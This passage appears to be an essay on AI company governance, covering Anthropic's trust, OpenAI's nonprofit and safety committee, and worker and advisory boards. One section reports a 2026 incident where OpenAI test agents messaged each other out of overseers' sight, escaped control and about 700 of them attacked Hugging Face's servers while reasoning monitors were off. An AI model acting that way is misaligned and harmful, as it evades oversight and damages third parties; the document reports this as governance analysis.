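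The trust is better suited to slower problems, such as a company that gradually stops keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic seems to have intended this, since it said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It said the trust would instead make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect them from theft by hostile states, even if a competitor reached the market first.

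The board's safety and risk committee provides closer oversight. In October its two members were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appointed both, though loops inferred this about Liddell by elimination because Anthropic's announcement did not say who had chosen him. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows what it takes to show that a product is safe before selling it. But drug companies need approval from a government regulator, which can refuse it, while Anthropic's committee is part of the company it oversees.

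There is little public evidence of how much the trustees influence Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that they encouraged the company to limit the rollout of its Mythos model. Anthropic did so, which probably cost it revenue. But the company's leaders may have wanted the same thing, so it is unclear whether the trustees changed the outcome. A decision on which the trustees and the founders disagreed would be a better test, but the public might never hear of one.

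Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its choice of directors fits that description. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run or overseen large organizations, and none of them became known for work on AI safety.

### Can shareholders override the trust?

Critics argued in 2024 that the trust might have much less power than it seemed. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large or published the trust agreement. The critics worried that big investors could remove the trust as soon as it cost them money, and that outsiders had no way to check.

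Morley and colleagues defend the override as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. This is a reasonable concern, since the trust was an experiment and its members could turn out to be reckless or incompetent. The required supermajority also rises as the trust gains power. But only stockholders get this protection, so the public could not override the trustees if they failed to serve it.

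The charter protects the trust more than the critics feared. Loops found nothing in the September version that lets other shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary shares requires the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. Any override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October. A separate voting agreement, which may limit the trustees' choice of directors, was also secret. Loops thought Anthropic might publish both documents as part of the listing.

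Removing the trust reportedly requires an 85% vote. If that means 85% of the general vote, investors cannot do it alone, because the founders hold about 61% of that vote. Amazon and Google, which might have looked like the main threat to the trust in 2024, mostly hold non-voting shares.

The founders could not do it alone either. They would need another 24 percentage points, or about three-fifths of the votes other people hold. If they gave away four-fifths of their shares, as they have pledged, they would need more than two-thirds of the others' votes.

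Mowshowitz's reading is less reassuring, because it lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. His reading and the reports of an 85% threshold may describe different ways of overruling it, or the 85% may not be a share of the general vote. On either account, the trust can't be overruled without the founders' agreement. Since the listing, the founders have been in a better position to override the trust than the investors the 2024 critics worried about.

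This weakens the trust as a check on the founders. Trustees who know the founders could organize a vote to remove them may avoid a confrontation, even if the founders never mention it. An 85% threshold would make such a vote hard to win, because Anthropic's leaders would have to persuade many public shareholders during a public dispute.

Power will shift toward the trust when the founders leave. Once the founders' group has had too few members for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times. When it ends, Anthropic cancels the founders' special share and the employees' class without payment. The trust would still elect most of the board, and no other group would have a guaranteed majority of the general vote. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust would therefore not have its greatest power until about a year and a half after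 most of the founders had left, which does little for people worried about the models Anthropic is building now.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone who is not committed to its mission. Reuters reported that in that case directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That is weak protection, because those provisions let directors decide how much weight to give the public's interests.

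### Guardians or representatives?

On a favorable reading, the trust gives outsiders something better than a vote. The trustees make no money from an early release, and their duties cover the people a release might hurt. They can also get information about Anthropic's models that the company would not give to the public. If the public elected the trustees, the electorate could number in the billions, few voters would know much about the candidates, and a rich company or a government could try to buy the result. According to UA.News, Anthropic warned investors that the trust's interests may differ from those of other shareholders. Someone who fears that shareholders will push for speed would see that difference as the trust's main purpose.

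The trust can also be read less favorably, as a second closed group. Anthropic's trustees answer to one another, to the company and to large stockholders, rather than to outsiders as a representative would. If they neglected the hospital's interests, the hospital could not vote them out or sue them.

Even honest, careful trustees could want something different from what the public wants. A trustee might believe that Anthropic should build more powerful models as fast as it can, to keep a less careful company from doing so first. Many of the people who would bear the risk might prefer that nobody build such models, and the trust has no known procedure for asking them.

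The second reading more accurately describes who holds power. The trust may well make Anthropic safer than a board elected entirely by investors would, but it does this by choosing different insiders. Anthropic could give outsiders a say in the trust without giving control to the public. It could let an outside body nominate one of the five trustees, or give someone other than the company and its stockholders the right to enforce the trust's purpose. The easiest step would be to publish every agreement that binds the trustees, so that the public could at least see how the trustees might lose their power.

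## Can OpenAI's nonprofit overrule its business?

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees and investors who had no vote on the board forced them to reverse the decision. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was back in charge and three of the four directors had lost their seats.

### How the board lost in 2023

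OpenAI's business was then a subsidiary of the nonprofit. The nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2% of the business, but the nonprofit's board controlled the management and owed its duties to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The directors accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them and gave the public few details.

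Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI without getting a board seat, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Reuters reported that investors were considering suing the board. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI but had almost no employees to run it.

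ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users at the time, but no organization could bargain on their behalf within a weekend. People whom a future model might harm had even less leverage. The directors, who lost the dispute, were the only participants with a legal duty to the wider public.

The directors who fired Altman may have deserved to lose, since they never fully explained their decision and the employees who wanted him back knew the company well. Either way, the nonprofit could not use its power without the cooperation of people who had no formal say.

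### The plan to split the nonprofit from the business

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal and AI policy advocates and former OpenAI staff, sent an open letter against the plan to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

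OpenAI changed course the next month, saying it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) mentioned its "detractors" and described a commission of respected leaders it had created to advise it. The critics probably had some influence, but only the attorneys general could object to the deal with legal force.

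The coalition also objected to the revised plan. Not For Private Gain warned that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the mission above investors' interests. The final deal, in October 2025, partly met that objection. The table follows the coalition's comparison.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
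| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | The choice of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| Must OpenAI stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and help it? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as a published principle |
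| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap on investors' returns | Roughly 9–19%, without the profits above the cap | 26%, without the profits above the cap, plus a right to more shares later |

Most of what outsiders won was part of what the nonprofit had before. The coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival is also weaker than it looks, because it is in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, and not in the company's certificate of incorporation. The coalition thinks OpenAI would have to put the promise in the certificate to make it legally binding.

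### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms. Bonta's office signed it with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Jennings issued a separate statement that she did not object to the deal, subject to largely the same conditions.

The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC. (These shares are unrelated to Anthropic's Class N, which carries almost no votes.) OpenAI Group also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, in most cases, create new shares that vote on directors. The foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, and the foundation would then lose these powers.

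The foundation can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, the foundation owned 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If each share carries one vote, shareholders who wanted to remove a director against the foundation's wishes would need about 90% of the shares it does not own, so Microsoft alone could block them. Even if they succeeded, the foundation would choose the replacement.

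This makes a revolt by investors difficult, but new share sales could make it easier. If they reduced the foundation's stake to 10%, investors would need only about 74% of the other shares. Anthropic's founders don't face this problem because their special share always carries 50.1% of the vote.

The most unusual condition is that, under the memorandum, directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. OpenAI Group's certificate exempts these decisions from the balancing that Delaware law requires of a PBC's directors. If a director thinks a model might help criminals shut down a hospital, the director may not weigh the revenue that shareholders would lose from a delay.

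On paper, this protects outsiders better than anything in the public parts of Anthropic's charter. But the memorandum does not define the boundary between safety and ordinary business. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not clearly covering other decisions in which profit can conflict with the public interest, such as lobbying. A director could also justify considering money as a means to the mission, by sincerely arguing that OpenAI needs revenue to build AGI before a less careful company does, and therefore that a quick release benefits humanity.

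### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the foundation's board, enforces the mission-only rule from day to day. It reviews how all of OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. The memorandum also requires a contract between the foundation and the business that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

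Delaying one model for a few weeks threatens investors and employees much less than dismissing the chief executive does, so the committee can use its power without starting another revolt. In this respect, the power to delay a model may be more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the board used in 2023.

The committee's chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board. The chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend its meetings as a nonvoting observer. He receives the information its directors regularly get, and anything else they get about safety and security. The memorandum does not bar the committee's other members from sitting on both boards.

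Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices can check the exact extent of the committee's authority. The nonprofit's board defined it in a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not published, and the contract with the business is also private. In November 2026, OpenAI described the committee's role more loosely than the memorandum does, writing that its decisions on whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be" reviewed by its internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. "May be" is an odd description of a right of approval. It might only mean that minor decisions never reach the committee, but OpenAI doesn't explain which ones do.

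### Nine people on both sides

The foundation's power over the business depends on whether its directors are willing to oppose the business. In autumn 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year. One of the nine is Altman, who runs the company the foundation is supposed to supervise. Another, Bret Taylor, chairs both boards.

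As directors of the foundation, these people must serve the mission and the public. As directors of the business, they must also weigh shareholders' financial interests, except on safety and security. Not For Private Gain argued that even careful, well-meaning directors would struggle to remember which duty applied, and that if most of them were loyal to the business, the foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported a blunter criticism, that the foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

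The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem in three ways:

- Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their duties. The business's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.
- A majority of the business's directors must be independent. The business's board decides who counts as independent.
- Within a year, a second foundation director had to serve on the foundation's board alone.

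OpenAI met the last condition on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, who had been one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that OpenAI chose him for publicity during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. Even if so, he has studied the dangers of advanced AI for years, unlike most of his new colleagues.

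His appointment added an independent director but didn't remove anyone's conflict of interest. The California memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to that role. Both phrases suggest that a sitting director would leave the business's board. OpenAI instead appointed a newcomer and kept the other nine directors in their existing roles. Delaware's condition requires only two directors who do not serve on the business's board, so the appointment clearly satisfies it. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the Californian condition as well.

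Some directors also have outside business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large OpenAI customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the business signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, while Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras. A strict definition of independence would therefore leave the foundation with few people who could judge the business from outside, though none of this proves that a director put private interests first.

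The foundation profits when the business grows. By December 2026 it was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report on Slashdot (*OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). Most of that wealth is its stake in OpenAI Group. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the restructuring, the foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at about $500 billion. A tenfold rise in the share price would take that to $5 trillion, even if the company issued no new shares.

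The foundation's directors have a good reason to want the share price to rise, because a larger endowment could pay for medical research and protection against AI's dangers. But they also have to decide whether to hold back a profitable model. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could tempt them to favor speed when the public might need caution.

### Why a state could bargain and the public could not

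OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general oversee charities. California's charity supervision law makes the attorney general primarily responsible for ensuring that charities keep to their purposes and protect their assets. The law also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, such as the Delaware nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and Attorney General Jennings's office says OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

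The two attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI wanted a structure that would let it raise more money, and an objection from either could have led to a long court fight over the charity's assets. Jennings's review took more than a year, and she hired her own lawyers and an investment bank to examine the terms. A user or a worried neighbor of a data center could have written to OpenAI with the same demands, but OpenAI did not need their agreement to restructure.

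The memorandum keeps some of this leverage alive. The foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to:

- a change of control of the business;
- a change to the business's mission;
- a reduction in the rights of its Class N shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The office may hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense. The memorandum does not let it veto the change, but it has three weeks to prepare a lawsuit. Senior executives must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's board committees must be available twice a year. Courts in San Francisco settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum covers only its two parties, so the public cannot sue if OpenAI breaks it.

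The public's protection therefore depends on two elected officials who have many other concerns. Voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect the one who represents humanity's interest in the charity. Californians elect the other, and California wants OpenAI to stay and grow. The memorandum's opening pages mention the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state, and its first condition requires both headquarters to stay there. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

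The state's financial interest might make an attorney general hesitate to damage OpenAI, although it did not stop Bonta from suing the company in November 2026. But a person in Kenya or Brazil, who belongs to "all of humanity" as much as a Californian does, cannot vote for either official.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued to enforce its promises. In *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in a federal court in California in spring 2026, he argued that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose he had paid for. American courts have traditionally left the enforcement of a charity's purpose to the attorney general. To sue, a donor usually has to show some special right, such as a condition attached to the gift. A hospital that has never given OpenAI anything cannot make that argument, even if an OpenAI model seriously harms it.

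The trial gave other outsiders useful information because directors had to answer questions under oath about matters that OpenAI had never explained to the public.

### Two formal delays

Kolter told the court on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions or requests for more data before a final review had delayed releases on many other occasions. He also testified that nobody at OpenAI had resisted when the committee used its authority.

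The best evidence that the foundation can overrule the business is that the committee has made OpenAI wait at least twice, which suggests that its approval is more than a formality. The informal delays may matter more, because staff who expect hard questions have a reason to run better tests before they ask for approval.

Kolter's account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A one-week wait for missing test results would be routine for a careful company, while a three-month halt over the sales staff's objections would show real independence. The lack of resistance may mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

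Taylor's testimony was less encouraging. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that it did not. He described the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". A nonprofit can supervise an AI lab without doing its own research, but Taylor's description left out that supervisory role, which the attorneys general had fought to keep with the nonprofit.

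The committee also seems to have little help. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business, though it had hired people to run its grant programs. The foundation had no chief executive either. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees.

Under the memorandum, the business must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could therefore demand a team of full-time safety reviewers, and the business could not easily refuse. If the foundation still has no such team, the most likely reason is that its directors have not asked for one.

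### The committee and the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested this oversight more severely than any planned release. It followed weeks of warning signs, which Not For Private Gain pieced together from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

- From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages on an improvised board inside its systems. A team noticed such messages that month but did not grasp what they meant.
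- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking skills, and advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
- Over a weekend later that month, around 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code.
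- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had not realized until then that its own models were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation by the research group METR later established much of what the agents had done. Neither the company nor the foundation has said publicly whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

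If nobody told the committee, its right of approval was useless when it was most needed, because members cannot stop a test they don't know about. OpenAI could fix this by requiring staff to report every escape or serious failure directly to the committee. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, a reporting rule would make no difference, and the committee would need more expert help or different members.

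The committee's powers may also be poorly suited to this kind of danger. The memorandum lets the committee review how OpenAI develops models, but the only drastic step it names is halting a "release", and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in a closed test. The committee's broader right to approve safety and security actions might cover a decision to restart such a test after a crash, depending on the private contract.

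OpenAI responded by isolating its tests more tightly, slowing some of its training and having the committee oversee the investigation. The committee's role makes sense if it had no part in the original decisions, but otherwise it is overseeing an inquiry into its own conduct.

The memorandum seems to have given Bonta less information than he needed. He had the right to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, but he still opened a formal investigation in September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he served a subpoena within weeks. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which he filed in November, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.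 It also states that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta's suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the business and accuses both of endangering the public. A year earlier, he had agreed not to object to a deal that relied on the foundation to keep the business safe. But his claims don't depend on OpenAI having a nonprofit parent, so the case may never resolve whether the foundation's directors failed in their duty to the mission.

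OpenAI rejects the charge of secrecy. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, described "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He pointed to the technical report, the independent investigation OpenAI commissioned and its warnings to the organizations affected. Those publications contain a lot of detail about the agents but much less about what the directors knew.

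### The annual report on the mission

The memorandum requires the business to publish, at least once a year, a report that demonstrates its progress toward its mission. Delaware law lets an ordinary public benefit corporation report less often, and only to its shareholders.

OpenAI had published no such report by early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance. The coalition expected the first one around the restructuring's anniversary in late October. It asked OpenAI to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when the committee had used its powers, how it learned of incidents and what staff it had. The coalition also asked whether the foundation's control would continue if OpenAI sold shares to the public.

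The attorneys general did not require OpenAI's report to cover any of these topics. OpenAI could write only about the foundation's grants, which are large and easy to praise, and leave out the committee. Readers would then not learn whether the foundation controls the company.

Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit's latest tax filing left out the word "safely", which had appeared in the mission statement in every earlier filing. The legally binding version of the mission, however, is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The memorandum kept that version in place, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to it. *OpenAI Report Card* therefore goes too far in describing the omission as removing safety from the mission. The new wording is still an odd choice for a charity whose strongest remaining powers concern safety.

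### OpenAI's case for a shared board

OpenAI says in *Our structure* that it deliberately has the same people serve on both boards so that the mission and commercial success "advance together", and to avoid "fragmented governance". The company also claims in *Built to benefit everyone* that the restructuring preserved the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

The argument for having the same directors on both boards has some merit. A foundation board made up of outsiders could easily know too little about the business, and might approve a dangerous model because it misunderstood the tests. Two boards hostile to each other could also repeat the chaos of 2023. Directors who follow the company's plans from the beginning can raise a concern months before a release, when changing course is still easy.

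A director can stay informed without a vote on the business's board. Kolter attends the board's meetings and receives its papers but owes no duty to the business's shareholders. Under OpenAI's plan, the second foundation-only director also becomes an observer. If this arrangement works for the person who leads safety oversight, it should work for other directors.

OpenAI also has a broader answer to the complaint that a few people hold too much power. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that a safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed", the Los Angeles Times reported. They compared AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. They mean that many people should have access to AI so that society can learn to cope with it. That access may well be useful, but it gives users no say over which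 models OpenAI builds or how it tests them. Drivers also had legislatures that could require seat belts over carmakers' objections.

The foundation could make itself more independent without a new law or anyone's permission, though the public would still have no vote on its directors. The foundation appoints the business's directors and can remove them. If four of the nine people who serve on both boards gave up their seats at the business, six of the foundation's 11 directors, a majority, would have no duty to shareholders when deciding whether to halt a model or dismiss a chief executive.

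## Do seats and panels for workers, users and the public change decisions?

Everyone who can formally halt a model at OpenAI or Anthropic got that position from people already inside the company, its trust or its nonprofit parent. A company could instead reserve a role in governance for outside stakeholders, such as a vote on the board or participation in an online survey. The usual forms give outsiders very different amounts of power.

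| Form | Who picks the people | What they see | Must the company act on their view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting board seat | Whoever the law or the charter names, such as the workforce | What other directors see | Yes, if they are part of a majority |
| Observer seat | Usually an investor or partner, under a contract | Board meetings and most board papers | No |
| Advisory panel | Usually the company | What the company shows them | No, unless it has promised to |
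| One-off public consultation | The company or researchers it works with | The questions and some background | No |

An observer seat lets its holder attend board meetings without voting, and it usually goes to someone who already has leverage. Microsoft got one at OpenAI after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the two companies' relationship. OpenAI now also uses an observer seat for safety oversight, with Zico Kolter observing the board of its business. No user or member of the public has a comparable seat.

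### What worker directors changed in Germany

The best evidence on voting seats comes from Europe, where workers in many countries elect some of their company's directors, a system economists call codetermination. Its effects are hard to measure because companies with worker directors differ from other companies in many ways. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) avoids this problem by using a change in German law.

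German stock corporations have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, can dismiss them, and often has to approve large investments. Until 1994, most stock corporations, however small, had to let workers elect a third of the supervisory board. The law dropped this requirement for corporations formed after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older corporations had to keep their worker directors. Two similar companies incorporated a few weeks apart could therefore differ permanently in whether they had worker directors.

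The economists compared corporations formed in the two years before the cutoff with those formed in the two years after it, 229 in total, and used social security records to track pay. They made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to check whether older companies paid more simply because of their age.

Worker directors made little difference to wages. The estimated effect on how well a company paid was between 0.4% and 2.3%, and the main comparisons rule out effects above about 4%. Workers' share of the company's income did not rise.

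Jäger and colleagues found no sign that codetermination reduces investment. Critics had predicted that workers would use their seats to extract money from the company, so investors would put less into it. In the simplest comparison, companies with worker directors had about 60% more fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, per employee, but the margin of error runs from slightly fewer assets to about 2.7 times as many. This is good evidence against a collapse in investment, but only weak evidence that worker directors increase it.

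The design of the seats probably explains much of this. Shareholders' representatives always had a majority, and supervisory boards do not set wages directly. Worker directors owe their legal duty to the corporation, not to the people who elected them. Votes on these boards are often unanimous, perhaps because the two sides persuade each other or because the minority sees no point in objecting.

### Finland, Norway and France

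In 1991, Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils, mainly to improve communication with management. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *Voice at Work*, found that the right raised productivity and reduced involuntary job losses during a recession. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, suggest that sharing information can help a company even when workers gain no formal power. This is the most encouraging evidence for advisory panels, but it comes from workers, who knew the workplace and whose cooperation the company needed every day.

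In Norway, workers at companies with worker directors have higher and steadier earnings. In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (2020), Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues attribute this to the companies being larger and more unionized. They conclude that workers would not gain from a law requiring board seats for them.

France is a useful test because relations between its unions and employers are much more hostile. A 2015 law extended the requirement for worker directors to companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. Most of these companies had to have only one, or two if the board was large. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) found that the law had no clear effect on wages, but fewer workers left or lost their jobs and companies used fewer temporary contracts. The companies performed no worse.

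French worker directors have full voting rights but rarely sit on board committees, according to *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025), which studied an earlier law from 2013. Their absence from committees would be a serious weakness at an AI developer. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a committee does the detailed work on safety, so a director who is not on it may hear about a problem only after the committee has settled it.

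Jäger, Schoefer and a colleague also compared ten major reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019 and found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or economic growth. National figures are too noisy to rule out modest effects in either direction.

The effect of a seat also depends on who fills it. German workplaces can elect works councils, which negotiate with management over matters such as working hours and dismissals. *Worker Representatives* (Budde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2025) reports that electing blue-collar representatives significantly reduced involuntary job losses. Blue-collar workers care more about job security than white-collar workers do, and their representatives seem to have acted on that.

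### Would a worker director make AI safer?

None of these studies measured harm to people outside the company. The companies in the German study were also small, typically with around 50 or 60 employees, and none made technology that could endanger people on other continents.

A minority of directors might influence safety decisions more easily than wages. A pay rise for workers costs the owners money, so the owners' directors have a reason to refuse it. A director who reports that managers ignored a failed test might persuade colleagues who did not know about it. The Finnish results are consistent with this, but they concern productivity, which both sides wanted.

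Workers may also want a risky release as much as investors do. Many of the OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return in 2023 were about to sell shares. If employees had elected a director that week, they would probably have chosen someone who supported him. The European evidence suggests that worker representatives are best at protecting jobs, which is what their voters most want from them. A hospital that fears an AI-assisted attack has no reason to expect these representatives to work as hard to protect it.

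A minority of worker directors could have more power at Anthropic than in Germany. Suppose workers elected two of Anthropic's seven directors, in place of two whom the trust now chooses. The founders' votes would still fill three seats and the trust would fill two, so any two of the three groups could outvote the third. Worker directors would decide the outcome whenever the trust and the founders disagreed. But the trust would lose its majority, which is the main check on the founders today.

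Neither company has to offer such seats. Anthropic's Class E shares give employees a vote on certain protections but do not let them elect a director. Congress did not enact Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018, which would have let employees elect 40% of the directors at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Both developers have long exceeded that threshold.

### Panels that the company picks

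AI developers have preferred advisory panels. When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. Google never disclosed the board's members or decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it influenced anything.

Google was more open about its next attempt, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. On 26 March 2019 it named eight outside members, who were to meet four times that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

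Google's employees had no seat on the council, but they had more influence over it than its members did. The episode also showed that hand-picked representatives are harder to defend than elected ones, because people who lose an election usually accept that the winner has a right to the job. Google had to defend each appointment on its merits, and it abandoned the council within ten days.

Meta has gone furthest in letting a panel make binding decisions. Since 2020 its Oversight Board has heard appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the other members, and it funds the board through a trust. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the board's policy advice but can reject it. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking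 program in the United States, and the board later criticized the company for acting hastily.

The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a post, and Meta has promised to comply, but the Board cannot stop Meta from training or releasing an AI model. The promise is still a useful precedent because it shows that a company can let outsiders make a defined type of decision without giving them control of the whole business. An AI developer could similarly promise to let outsiders decide whether to release a model that crosses a published danger threshold.

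OpenAI created an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 to advise it on healthy uses of ChatGPT and Sora, its video generator. Hours later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. All eight council members opposed the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access the erotic conversations. OpenAI's software for estimating age at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives a figure of roughly 100 million underage users a week, so about 12 million of them would be mistaken for adults at that rate.

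OpenAI kept working on the feature. According to The Decoder, it postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026 but said the feature was still coming. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products, and also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. The council may have contributed to the delay, but its members had no power to require one, and the age-checking software gave OpenAI a strong reason to wait whatever they thought.

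OpenAI's nonprofit commission had similar problems with its timing and limited power. OpenAI created the commission in April 2025, when the company still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, pointed out that OpenAI needed to strengthen support for that plan. The members were the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, the health philanthropist Robert Ross and the political adviser Jack Oliver. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors, convened the group. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*, OpenAI asked them for guidance on its charitable work, not on who should control the company.

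The commission's July report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (2025), urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its commitment to safety. The members also wanted the nonprofit to keep control, because they considered the technology "too consequential" for a corporation to govern alone, as an Associated Press report in Newsday put it. Their recommendations were not binding, and two months before the report, OpenAI had already dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

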